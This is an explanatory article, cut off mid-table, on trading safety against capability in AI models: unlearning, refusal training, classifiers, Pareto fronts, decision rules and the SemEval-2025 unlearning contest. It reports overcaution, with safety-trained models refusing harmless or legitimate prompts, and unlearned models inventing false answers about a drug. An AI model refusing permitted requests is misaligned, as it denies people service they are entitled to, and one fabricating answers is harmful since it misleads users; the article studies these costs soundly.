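# Choosing operating points when safety interventions trade off against capability

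## Background: safety interventions, their costs and four ways to choose

A safety intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI model, or to the system around it, to reduce the harmful help people can get from it. Most of these changes also cause collateral damage, which is the loss of legitimate capability or service. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses does worse on ordinary virology, and a filter that blocks questions about poisons also blocks some questions from toxicology students.

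Most interventions have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker, such as a number of training steps or a cut-off score. An operating point is one setting together with the remaining risk and retained capability that result from it. Choosing among operating points is an example of what decision analysts call multi-criteria choice, and the rules for making such choices predate language models.

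### Three kinds of intervention

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. It uses a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should not change. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their forget set held biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, and their retain set was text from Wikipedia. Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), first records how the model's internal activations differ between a prompt that begins "You are a novice at" some dangerous subject and one that begins "You are an expert at" it. Training then shifts the activations on hazardous text towards the novice side, while a penalty limits changes to the activations on ordinary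 text. Unlearning is stronger with more training steps or a lighter penalty. Li and colleagues searched between 10 and 1,000 training batches for the right amount.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge. The setting usually adjusted is the share of refusal examples in the training data. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied this share for a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the amount of general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. With 10% general data, refusals made up about 76% of the mix, and the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also 11 of 34 legitimate ones. With 50% general data, refusals made up about 42% of the mix, and the model refused 14 of the 16 harmful prompts and only 2 of the 34 legitimate ones. These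 figures illustrate the trade-off but measure it only roughly, because with 16 harmful prompts, a single response changes the refusal rate by more than six percentage points.

Larger models show the same pattern. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety training that made two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters withstand over 90% of harmful prompts, while they refused over 20% of harmless prompts that look toxic. The share of safety examples is not a dependable control, though. In *DataRx* (2026), better safety generally came with more refusals of harmless prompts, but with one dataset a larger share of safety examples made the model less safe, perhaps because the examples were of poor quality.

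A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model that scores each request or reply for harm, and the system blocks or diverts whatever scores above a decision threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in public use. When the classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but produces more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard blocks or diverts.

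Developers can decide how much loss of usefulness they will accept and set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users. Testers then have to measure how much protection the classifier provides at that threshold.

### Two tests and the chance level

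Research on unlearning relies on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law, and is the common measure of retained capability, though its average can hide the loss of a single subject. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote its questions about precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics so that they could publish the test without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. They report 4,157 questions, while *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software suite for comparing unlearning methods, reports 3,668. A good unlearning result is a low WMDP score and an MMLU score close to the original.

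Each question offers four answers, so a model that guessed every time would score 25% on average, which is the chance level. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, a relative fall of 55%. But only 40.5 points of the original score were above chance, and CUT removed 36.2 of them, or 89%. A rough model of guessing gives the same result. If a model has the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 65.5% then corresponds to k = 54%, and 29.3% to about 6%.

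A floor effect can also hide a loss of capability. Menezes and colleagues gave their model three Brazilian exams before and after safety training, and it scored around the 25% chance level both times. The unchanged scores are not evidence that the training did no harm, because the model was already doing about as well as guessing before the training.

### What the weight in the training loss means

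Training adjusts a model so as to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The usual loss for unlearning is

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget falls as the model moves away from what it had learned about the forget set. L_retain rises as the model's behaviour on the retain set gets worse or drifts from the original. The weight α, written λ in some papers, sets how heavily L_retain counts during training, so a larger α makes unlearning gentler. For example, if α = 100, a step that lowers L_forget by 10 and raises L_retain by 0.01 changes the total loss by −10 + 1 = −9, and training favours it. If α = 5,000, the same step changes the total loss by −10 + 50 = +40, and training favours a different step.

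Suitable values of α can differ widely between models, so α can't be read as the value a developer puts on capability relative to safety. Li and colleagues settled on α = 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and α = 7 for Yi-34B. On that reading, they cared about 700 times more about the smaller model's abilities. Yet the two results were fairly close, with WMDP biology scores of 29.3% and 30.9% and drops of 1.5 and 3.9 points on MMLU. The losses in CUT are squared distances between activations inside the network, and a given distance may not correspond to the same change in test scores in different models.

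The weight in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) controls what the paper calls "the retain strength". In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), larger values instead mean more forgetting, and the researchers added the value 0.95 for one family of models because training was more stable at that value. This is an engineering reason, unrelated to how much anyone minds the risk. Even specialists can lose track of the direction. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) multiply the retain loss by their weight but warn that large values can compromise retention, which is backwards for their own formula.

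Their main complaint is still sound: the weight gives "no explicit control" over how much retained ability the model loses. They cap the retain loss instead, and *BLUR* (2025) recasts unlearning as a two-level problem, which is closer to a priority order. Both are training methods. Someone judging the finished model needs a different kind of weight, the number of MMLU points that one WMDP point is worth, and can set it before training starts.

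### Dominance and the Pareto front

Take an invented model that scores 65% on WMDP biology and 60% on MMLU, and four invented settings of an unlearning method.

| Operating point | WMDP biology, % (lower is better) | MMLU, % (higher is better) | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 59 | Yes |
| B | 40 | 56 | Yes |
| C | 45 | 52 | No: B is better on both |
| D | 27 | 40 | Yes |

One operating point dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C, so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick C. None of A, B and D dominates another, because each reduction in risk also lowers capability. These three form the Pareto front, the set of available operating points that no other available point dominates. The unmodified model, which scores 60% on MMLU, would also be on the front if leaving it unmodified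 were an option.

Real comparisons contain dominated points too. Li and colleagues compared CUT with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B, using WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, MMLU and the conversation test MT-Bench. CUT dominates all three. SCRUB, one of the earlier methods, does not dominate another, LLMU. It beats LLMU by 14 points on biology and 8 on MMLU, and also wins on conversation, but its cybersecurity score of 38.4% is slightly worse than LLMU's 38.2%. An appendix to the same paper lists different scores for SCRUB, including 37.3% on cybersecurity, and with those scores it does dominate LLMU. Each measure an analyst adds gives a weak option another chance to avoid being dominated, even by a difference as small as 0.2 points.

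Changing a setting moves a method along its front, while a better method extends the front outward. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) claims that its method, SAGO, pushes the front outward, because it kept substantially more capability than its rivals at a similar WMDP biology score of about 28%. Some papers use these terms more loosely. In *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) count stronger forgetting "without disproportionate loss of retention" as a Pareto improvement, although dominance allows no loss at all.

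### Four decision rules

Since dominance leaves several candidates standing, people add a rule. Four are in common use, and on the same table they need not agree.

- Under Pareto reporting, the analyst publishes every point on the front and leaves the choice to the reader. Here that means A, B and D.
- A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results, and the highest total wins. With a weight of 1 on MMLU and −1 on WMDP, B gets 56 − 40 = 16, ahead of D with 13, C with 7 and A with 1.
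- A threshold rule rejects any option that falls short of a set level on some measure. Requiring at least 55% on MMLU leaves A and B, and something else has to decide between them.
- A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important measure first and uses the next only to break ties. If remaining risk comes first, D wins, and its 40% on MMLU never enters into it.

### Ranking, selecting and deploying

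Researchers and developers apply these rules to three decisions that look alike and ask for different things.

A paper that ranks methods must compare them even though each can produce many operating points. The main danger is that the comparison is unfair because one method has been tuned more carefully than another. Dorna and colleagues therefore gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials. In one comparison of training mixes, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) takes every run at epoch 4 to avoid comparing separately chosen best versions. Readers of a ranking will have different uses in mind, which is a reason to show them the Pareto front as well as a winner.

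Choosing a checkpoint, one saved copy of a model from a training run, requires measures that give a single answer and take little compute, because the choice is often repeated many times. Dorna and colleagues chose theirs on forgetting and general usefulness alone. They left out privacy because their privacy measures require a comparison model that has never seen the forget set, which developers seldom have. When they added privacy back for the final ranking, the method GradDiff fell from first place to last. A measure that is good enough for choosing among one's own checkpoints may be a poor basis for public claims about which method is best.

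Before deployment, a developer must decide whether any option is good enough. Suppose the developer will release the invented model only if it scores at most 35% on WMDP biology and at least 50% on MMLU. A, B and C carry too much risk and D has lost too much capability, so the developer should release none of them, even though the front still has three points and a weighted sum would still rank one option first. The evidence should also be more robust at this stage. Dorna and colleagues recommend stress tests, such as retraining the model on the forget set to see how fast the knowledge returns, for final audits before deployment, since these tests need access to the model's weights and extra computing.

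Developers also have a wider range of alternatives. Li and colleagues suggest serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost every biology question, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It had considered holding the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have delayed access even for people who had no biology questions.

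## One competition's results ranked by four rules

The four rules also disagree on published results. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning contest that drew more than 100 entries from 26 teams. On the larger of the contest's two models, the entry with the highest final score lost because it fell below a separate minimum for retained capability. Other reasonable rules would have picked other entries.

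### How the contest worked

The organisers trained two open models, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, to memorise a collection of documents. The collection held 393 short stories written by another model, 405 invented biographies with fake phone numbers and Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. About half of each kind went into the forget set and the rest into the retain set. Teams submitted code instead of finished models, and the organisers ran it on a private portion of the documents.

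Each resulting model received three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. One of them, the task aggregate, combines 12 measures of memorisation. The organisers tested whether the model could continue a text and whether it could answer questions about it, for each of the three kinds of document in both the forget set and the retain set (2 × 3 × 2 = 12). A forget-set result of x counts as 1 − x, so forgetting raises the score.

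They then took the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. One low value pulls it down sharply, and one zero makes it zero. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, scored at least 0.951 on all six forget-set measures but only 0.493 on continuing the stories its model was supposed to retain. The team's 12 measures have an ordinary average of 0.873 and a harmonic mean of 0.827.

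The membership-inference score reflects whether an outsider could tell that the model had once trained on the forgotten texts. The test compares how well the model predicts those texts with how well it predicts similar texts it never saw. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attacker can only guess, and the score penalises any distance from it:

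score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

An AUC near 1 means that the model still recognises the texts. An AUC near 0 means that it predicts them unusually badly, which also makes them identifiable. Both produce a score near zero, so the score alone can't distinguish too little unlearning from too much. ZJUKLAB scored 0.048, which corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. Ramakrishna and colleagues interpreted this as incomplete removal. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that they built the entry by merging two models. In their own tests, one of the two scored 0.045 with an AUC of 0.022, which means too much unlearning.

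The third score is accuracy on MMLU, and the final score is the arithmetic mean of the three. For the 7B model, the organisers also required an MMLU score above 0.371, which they give as 75% of the score before unlearning. This was meant to exclude trivial solutions that wreck the model but still do well on the other two scores.

The competition tested the removal of sensitive data, not dangerous capability. An entry succeeded if the model could no longer reproduce particular stories, addresses and biographies, whereas an intervention against biological weapons has to remove something much broader. Membership inference also has no obvious counterpart in the weapons case, since a developer worried about weapons has little reason to hide which papers the model was trained on. The scores therefore illustrate how decision rules behave, but they don't indicate how much danger these methods would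 remove or how much capability would be lost.

The best settings may not carry over either. In *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Dosajh and Sanghi (2025) adapted a method that researchers had used on hazardous knowledge in a network's earlier layers. They found that it removed facts such as phone numbers better from later layers. Another team traced the same kind of facts to the earliest layers, so it is still unclear which layers to target, even for sensitive data.

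### The 7B scores

The table lists the top five eligible teams and SHA256, the team the organisers disqualified. The harmonic mean in the last column is recalculated from the three scores and was not used in the official ranking.

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.518 |
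| AILS-NTUA (winner) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.646 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.125 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.281 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.351 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.000 |

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried to limit collateral damage by changing only the first six layers of the network and increasing the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss rose. This protected the retain set. The task aggregate was 0.964, so none of the 12 measures can have been below 0.69. But the method damaged general knowledge, which the retain set did not cover.

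The team also had some reason to expect to pass, because versions that changed only these layers scored between 0.410 and 0.477 on MMLU in its own tests on the public data. The private data were about twice as large, and Agrawal and Huang suspect that their algorithm overfitted to them.

### What each rule selects

Pareto reporting eliminates none of the six teams, because each team beats every other on at least one of the three measures. SHA256, for example, has the best task aggregate and membership-inference score but the worst MMLU score. Some of the margins are tiny. AILS-NTUA beats YNU by 0.708 on membership inference and by 0.007 on MMLU, and YNU stays on the Pareto front only because its task aggregate is 0.007 higher.

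The front can also include a useless model. One of the organisers' baselines had a task aggregate of 0 and an MMLU score of 0.269, close to guessing. Its membership-inference score of 0.916 is higher than any in the table, so none of the six teams dominates it.

The plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and without the floor SHA256 wins:

- SHA256: (0.964 + 0.894 + 0.275) / 3 = 0.711
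- AILS-NTUA: (0.827 + 0.847 + 0.443) / 3 = 0.706

SHA256 gains 0.184 on the first two scores and loses 0.168 on MMLU, so a slightly heavier weight on MMLU would reverse the order. The gap of 0.005 is also too small to mean much. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues ran eleven configurations of their winning method with three random seeds each in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), and the spread in the final score ranged from 0.012 to 0.091 across configurations.

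Further down the ranking, averaging gives too much credit to models that have lost most of their knowledge. *NeuroReset* (Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, 2025) reports a 7B entry with a task aggregate of 0.152 and an MMLU score of 0.232, which is below chance. Its membership-inference score of 0.876 raised its average to 0.420, above the 0.376 of the team that officially came fourth.

Replacing the plain average with a harmonic mean puts AILS-NTUA first without any floor:

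- AILS-NTUA: 3 / (1/0.827 + 1/0.847 + 1/0.443) = 0.646
- SHA256: 3 / (1/0.964 + 1/0.894 + 1/0.275) = 0.518

ZJUKLAB falls from third of the six to fifth because the reciprocal of its membership inference score, 0.048, is almost 21, far larger than the other two terms. It ends up behind Mr. Snuffleupagus, whose task aggregate is less than half as high. Whether that is fair depends on how much weight membership inference should have, which was determined by the choice of mean and never discussed.

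The official rule excluded systems that scored below 0.371 on MMLU, then ranked the rest by their plain average. SHA256 scored 0.275 on MMLU and was excluded, so AILS-NTUA won. AILS-NTUA scored 0.443 on MMLU, so a threshold above that would have excluded it too.

| MMLU floor | Winner among the six by plain average |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | SHA256, 0.711 |
| 0.371 (official) | AILS-NTUA, 0.706 |
| 0.44 | AILS-NTUA, 0.706 |
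| 0.45 | ZJUKLAB, 0.487 |
| 0.48 | Mr. Snuffleupagus, 0.376 |

Moving the floor from 0.44 to 0.45 would have given first place to an entry with a far lower final score. A floor of 90% of the original MMLU score, about 0.445, sounds as natural as 75% and would have excluded the winner. The table assumes that the entries would have stayed the same, but teams adapt to the floor they face. Most 7B submissions finished above the 0.371 floor, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before their scores fell below it.

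The winner under a lexicographic rule depends on which criterion comes first. If forgetting comes first, SHA256 wins, because it leads the six teams on both the task aggregate and membership inference. The task aggregate is not a pure measure of forgetting, since half of it rewards remembering the retain set. Among the five eligible teams, the winner depends on which score is used, because ZJUKLAB has the best task aggregate and AILS-NTUA has the best membership-inference score.

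The highest possible task aggregate may not be the right aim. Premptis and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on the retain set alone, and it scored only 0.844 despite never having learned the forget set. The invented biographies all follow one template and the email addresses follow from the names, so a model can get part of a "forgotten" text right without having seen it. The comparison is rough because the 0.844 comes from the public training data and the contest scores come from private data. Still, it suggests that a score of 0.964 may reflect something other than clean forgetting, such as broken output on the forget set.

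With MMLU first, Mr. Snuffleupagus wins with 0.485, ahead of ishumei-Chinchunmei with 0.481. The rule doesn't account for how little the winning model forgot. Dosajh and Sanghi list an AUC of 0.872 for it, and the formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.372 = 0.256, the score in the table. An attacker could still tell quite reliably that the model had trained on the texts it was meant to forget. This rule would select the unmodified model if that were an option, since it scored about 0.494.

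### Correcting MMLU for chance

The raw MMLU scores make SHA256's loss look smaller than it was, because they include the 0.25 that guessing would earn. The share of the above-chance part that survives unlearning is

retained share = (score − 0.25) / (original − 0.25)

The organisers' floor implies an original score of 0.371 / 0.75 = 0.495, which agrees with the 0.494 they report elsewhere in their paper.

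- SHA256: (0.275 − 0.25) / (0.495 − 0.25) = 0.10
- AILS-NTUA: (0.443 − 0.25) / (0.495 − 0.25) = 0.79
- The floor: (0.371 − 0.25) / (0.495 − 0.25) = 0.49

SHA256's model kept about a tenth of its above-chance accuracy. A team could lose half of its model's above-chance accuracy and still satisfy the "75%" floor. Keeping 75% of the above-chance accuracy would have required a score of about 0.434. AILS-NTUA would have met that threshold, and YNU would have cleared it by 0.002.

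Agrawal and Huang give a different original score, 0.509, and describe the result as a 46% decrease. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how each group ran the test. It hardly matters here, since with 0.509 as the original score, SHA256 kept 10% of its above-chance accuracy, AILS-NTUA kept 75%, and the floor was 47%.

The correction also changes the winner under the plain average. With the retained share in place of raw MMLU, AILS-NTUA gets (0.827 + 0.847 + 0.79) / 3 = 0.82 and SHA256 gets (0.964 + 0.894 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.65. The weights are still equal and there is still no floor, but AILS-NTUA now wins by a wide margin. Raw MMLU could only vary between about 0.25 and 0.5 in this contest, while the other two scores could range from 0 to 1, so equal weights gave retained capability much less influence than they seemed to.

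No correction to an MMLU score can reveal damage that MMLU doesn't test. ZJUKLAB's entry kept 90% of its above-chance accuracy. But when Xu and colleagues asked their unlearned model 50 common-knowledge questions, it scored 0.35, against 0.88 for the original model. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it produced a string of sixes. Premptis and colleagues show a similar fault in the winning model, which answered a question about a forgotten birth date with a long run of the digits 2 and 5. A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of failure because the model never has to write out an answer.

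### The 1B track

The organisers set no floor for the smaller model, because its MMLU score was already close to chance before any unlearning.

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
| SHA256 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| Atyaephyra | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.586 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
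| ZJUKLAB | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.483 |

SHA256 took second place with the approach that had removed nine-tenths of the 7B model's above-chance accuracy. It may have done the same kind of harm here, but MMLU could not show it. Agrawal and Huang put the original score at 0.27, only 0.02 above chance. They also say that their 1B model kept 88% of its original accuracy, but pure guessing would have kept 93% (0.25 / 0.27).

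The MMLU scores determined fourth place, although they should not affect the ranking, since all five are at or below chance and lie within 0.008 of each other. ZJUKLAB leads Mr. Snuffleupagus by 1.207 to 1.205 on the other two scores combined, but trails by 0.007 on MMLU, which reverses their order. A rule that put MMLU first would have ranked Mr. Snuffleupagus first in the track with a score of exactly 0.250, which is chance level.

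Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, applied their own limit when choosing among the many settings they tried on the 1B model. The runs that trained only on the forget set got the highest final scores, up to 0.550, but their MMLU scores fell to 0.229, compared with around 0.28 in most other runs. Several had exactly the same MMLU score, perhaps because the models had collapsed into choosing the same letter every time. Sun and Li discarded the forget-only runs as contrary to the purpose of the contest, and judged a run with a final score of 0.421 and an MMLU score of 0.275 to be their best.

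## Measuring collateral damage

MMLU missed the damage to ZJUKLAB's contest entry, and every other test has gaps too, so evaluators should choose tests by first considering what the intervention is likely to break. Unlearning tends to damage knowledge of subjects close to the target, and sometimes the ability to write sensibly. Refusal training can weaken a model's reasoning, and both refusal training and classifiers can block harmless requests.

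### One unlearning method, subject by subject

Li and colleagues published CUT's scores on four MMLU subjects alongside the average. Later versions of the paper present the method as RMU, with slightly different figures. The scores below are for CUT.

| MMLU score, % | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
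| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr-7B's virology score fell to about chance level, although its average score barely changed. Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security and 15 on college computer science, which was not a target.

The choice of retain set probably contributed. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because material too similar to the forget set retaught the model what it had just unlearned. This left nothing in the training data to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

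The subject scores also change the comparison with earlier methods. CUT dominated LLMU, SCRUB and SSD on the four headline measures, but all three kept virology scores of 40% or 41%, so CUT no longer dominates any of them once virology is included. The older methods also removed less of the hazardous knowledge, so their higher virology scores don't show that they are more precise. A fair test of precision would compare methods at the same WMDP score.

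Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test of precision on harmless subjects, naming in advance what the model should lose and what it should keep. When they unlearned international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning economics lowered its econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Unlearning physics lowered its mathematics score only slightly, from 34.6% to 33.5%.

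### How an average hides a lost subject

Virology makes up 166 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set. Zephyr-7B's scores correspond to 87 correct answers before unlearning and 38 after, so the effect on the total is

(87 − 38) / 14,042 = 0.35 percentage points

The 13 correct answers lost on computer security lower the overall score by another 0.09 points. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the virology loss would still lower the average by only 29.5 / 57 = 0.52 points.

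The full score can also overstate collateral damage, because it includes the target subjects. The two law subjects make up about 12% of MMLU's questions, and the score on them fell by 33.8 points. That drop accounts for about 4 of the 7.8 points the model lost overall. The other 3.8 came from subjects that the method should have left alone. Analysts should therefore exclude the target subjects from MMLU before using it to measure retained capability.

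One remedy is to report the largest fall in any subject. Among the four subjects in the table, CUT's largest fall on Zephyr-7B is 29.5 points and SCRUB's is 11.8, although SCRUB's overall average fell more than four times as much. A worst-subject score makes severe damage to one subject easy to see. But it treats every subject as equally important, and because some subjects have only about 100 questions, the largest of 57 falls will be partly due to chance.

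Another remedy is to weight each subject by how much people use it. In an invented example, virology makes up 0.1% of requests to a general chatbot and 40% of requests from a public health laboratory. Outside virology, Zephyr-7B lost about 1.2 points on average.

- General chatbot: 0.001 × 29.5 + 0.999 × 1.2 = 1.2 points
- Laboratory: 0.4 × 29.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 12.5 points

Weighting by use gives a better estimate of the total service lost, but for the general chatbot it obscures the loss to virologists even more than MMLU does. It protects a small group only if the developer calculates a separate figure for that group.

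### Tests close to the target

The most direct remedy is to write new questions about harmless topics near the target. Ko, Just and colleagues did this in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They took 200 passages from the biology forget set, picked five keywords from each, and had a language model write harmless questions about them. They removed any question answerable from the forget set, which left 105.

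A second model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Unlearning lowered the average grade from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers got a 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions the unlearned model would fail. On the resulting set, 98.7% of answers got the lowest grade. This shows that more failures exist, but not how often users would run into one, because the search kept only questions that had produced failures.

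Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage spreads. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. One experiment used gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly and has no retain loss to limit the damage. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the forget set, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics. Unrelated topics suffered almost as much as the same topic, so a near-target test should supplement a general one, not replace it. These figures cover one model and one method, and the two other methods they tried did much less damage.

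They also defined a ratio that compares damage across runs of different strength. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

ρ = log(perplexity after / before on the tested text) / log(perplexity after / before on the forget set)

A ratio near 0 means the unlearning was selective, and a ratio of 1 means that performance on the tested text degraded as much as on the target. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other text about the same topic and 2.42-fold on other topics. Those averages give ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

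Su and colleagues could partly predict the ratio before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the two sets of text were. For this model and method, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation on topics left out of its training, but their three predictors explained only 57% to 71% on a final reserved topic. A developer could use such predictions to decide which neighbouring subjects to test.

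Other studies agree that damage concentrates near the target. *GONE* (2026) reports that facts resembling the target suffered most while the aggregate score for retained facts held up. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares how much 12 methods change Llama-3.1-8B on the target, on neighbouring concepts and on generic text. RMU's changes were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24% respectively, so its effect on the target was about 29 times its effect on generic text but only 1.2 times its effect on neighbouring concepts. RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it changed the neighbours at least as much as the target, so a developer can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

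To protect the neighbours during training, *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) proposes sampling retain examples more often when they are close to the forget set. But the questions used for this protection can't also be used to test it. When Ko and colleagues added failed questions to the retain set of another method, LLMU, the share of near-target answers with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%. After they added newly found failures in a second round, it rose to 65.2%, even though many of the near-target test questions were in the training data. Retraining the finished model on the failed questions restored the answers but also raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to between 10% and 90%, depending on the training objective.

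### Intended and accidental loss

Some loss of knowledge near the target is deliberate. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels. They think a model should keep the first, general biology, and unlearn the second, the expert topics that WMDP tests, such as methods for reconstructing viruses. Removing the second should make the third, instructions for weapons, harder to produce. On this view, a model that still did well on advanced virology would not have unlearned enough.

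But the argument doesn't justify the whole fall in virology. Li and colleagues themselves concluded that CUT "unlearns too much", because it removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They also considered removal harder to justify in cybersecurity, where most knowledge helps both defenders and attackers, and they didn't unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

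The most useful way to separate intended from accidental losses is to have subject experts label the test questions before unlearning, marking which ones the model should still answer. Suppose they mark 20 of MMLU's 166 virology questions as too dangerous. Zephyr-7B lost 49 correct answers, so at most 20 of those losses would be intended and at least 29 would be accidental. Experts who label the questions after unlearning may be tempted to call any question the model can no longer answer dangerous.

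Ko and colleagues instead use an automatic rule that counts a loss as accidental only if the forget set does not contain the answer. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats everything in the forget set as dangerous. Their biology forget set came from research papers full of ordinary science, and if it happened to include a definition of COVID-19, losing that definition would count as intended. The broader and less carefully chosen the forget set, the more collateral damage is counted as intended.

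A third approach is to retrain a model from scratch without the forget set and see what it can still do. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) does this with image classifiers and counts as collateral only the losses that retraining would have avoided. Retraining is usually too expensive for a large language model. It also shows what a model loses when the data is removed, which is not quite the same as what people wanted it to lose.

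An evaluation should still count the capability losses that the developer intended. A vaccine researcher who can't get an answer is equally affected whether or not the developer meant to withhold it. The distinction between intended and accidental losses matters mainly because a more precise method could avoid the accidental ones, while the developer has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the intended ones.

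### Fluency and open-ended work

After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr-7B scored 45.2% on MMLU, well above chance, but got the lowest possible score, 1.00, on MT-Bench, where a second model grades its answers in a conversation. MMLU did not show the collapse because it is usually scored only by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart. A model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. The invented description is arguably worse for a user because it looks like a normal answer. Gu and colleagues therefore test whether a model responds that it doesn't know, and whether it still does so when asked again.

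Some badly damaged models often chose "I don't know" when it was added as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. They chose the fifth option about as often when it instead contained an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, so they were responding to its position rather than honestly admitting ignorance.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures general writing quality by having a judge compare the unlearned model's answers to everyday instructions with the original model's. If unlearning did no harm, the unlearned model should win about half the time. This comparison can detect changes in quality on tasks with no single right answer. But everyday instructions rarely involve subjects close to the unlearned one, so the comparison, like MMLU, can miss severe damage to one of those subjects.

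### Reasoning after safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model that reasons step by step loses after refusal training. They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain examples contain long reasoning. Accuracy is the average score on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

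| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
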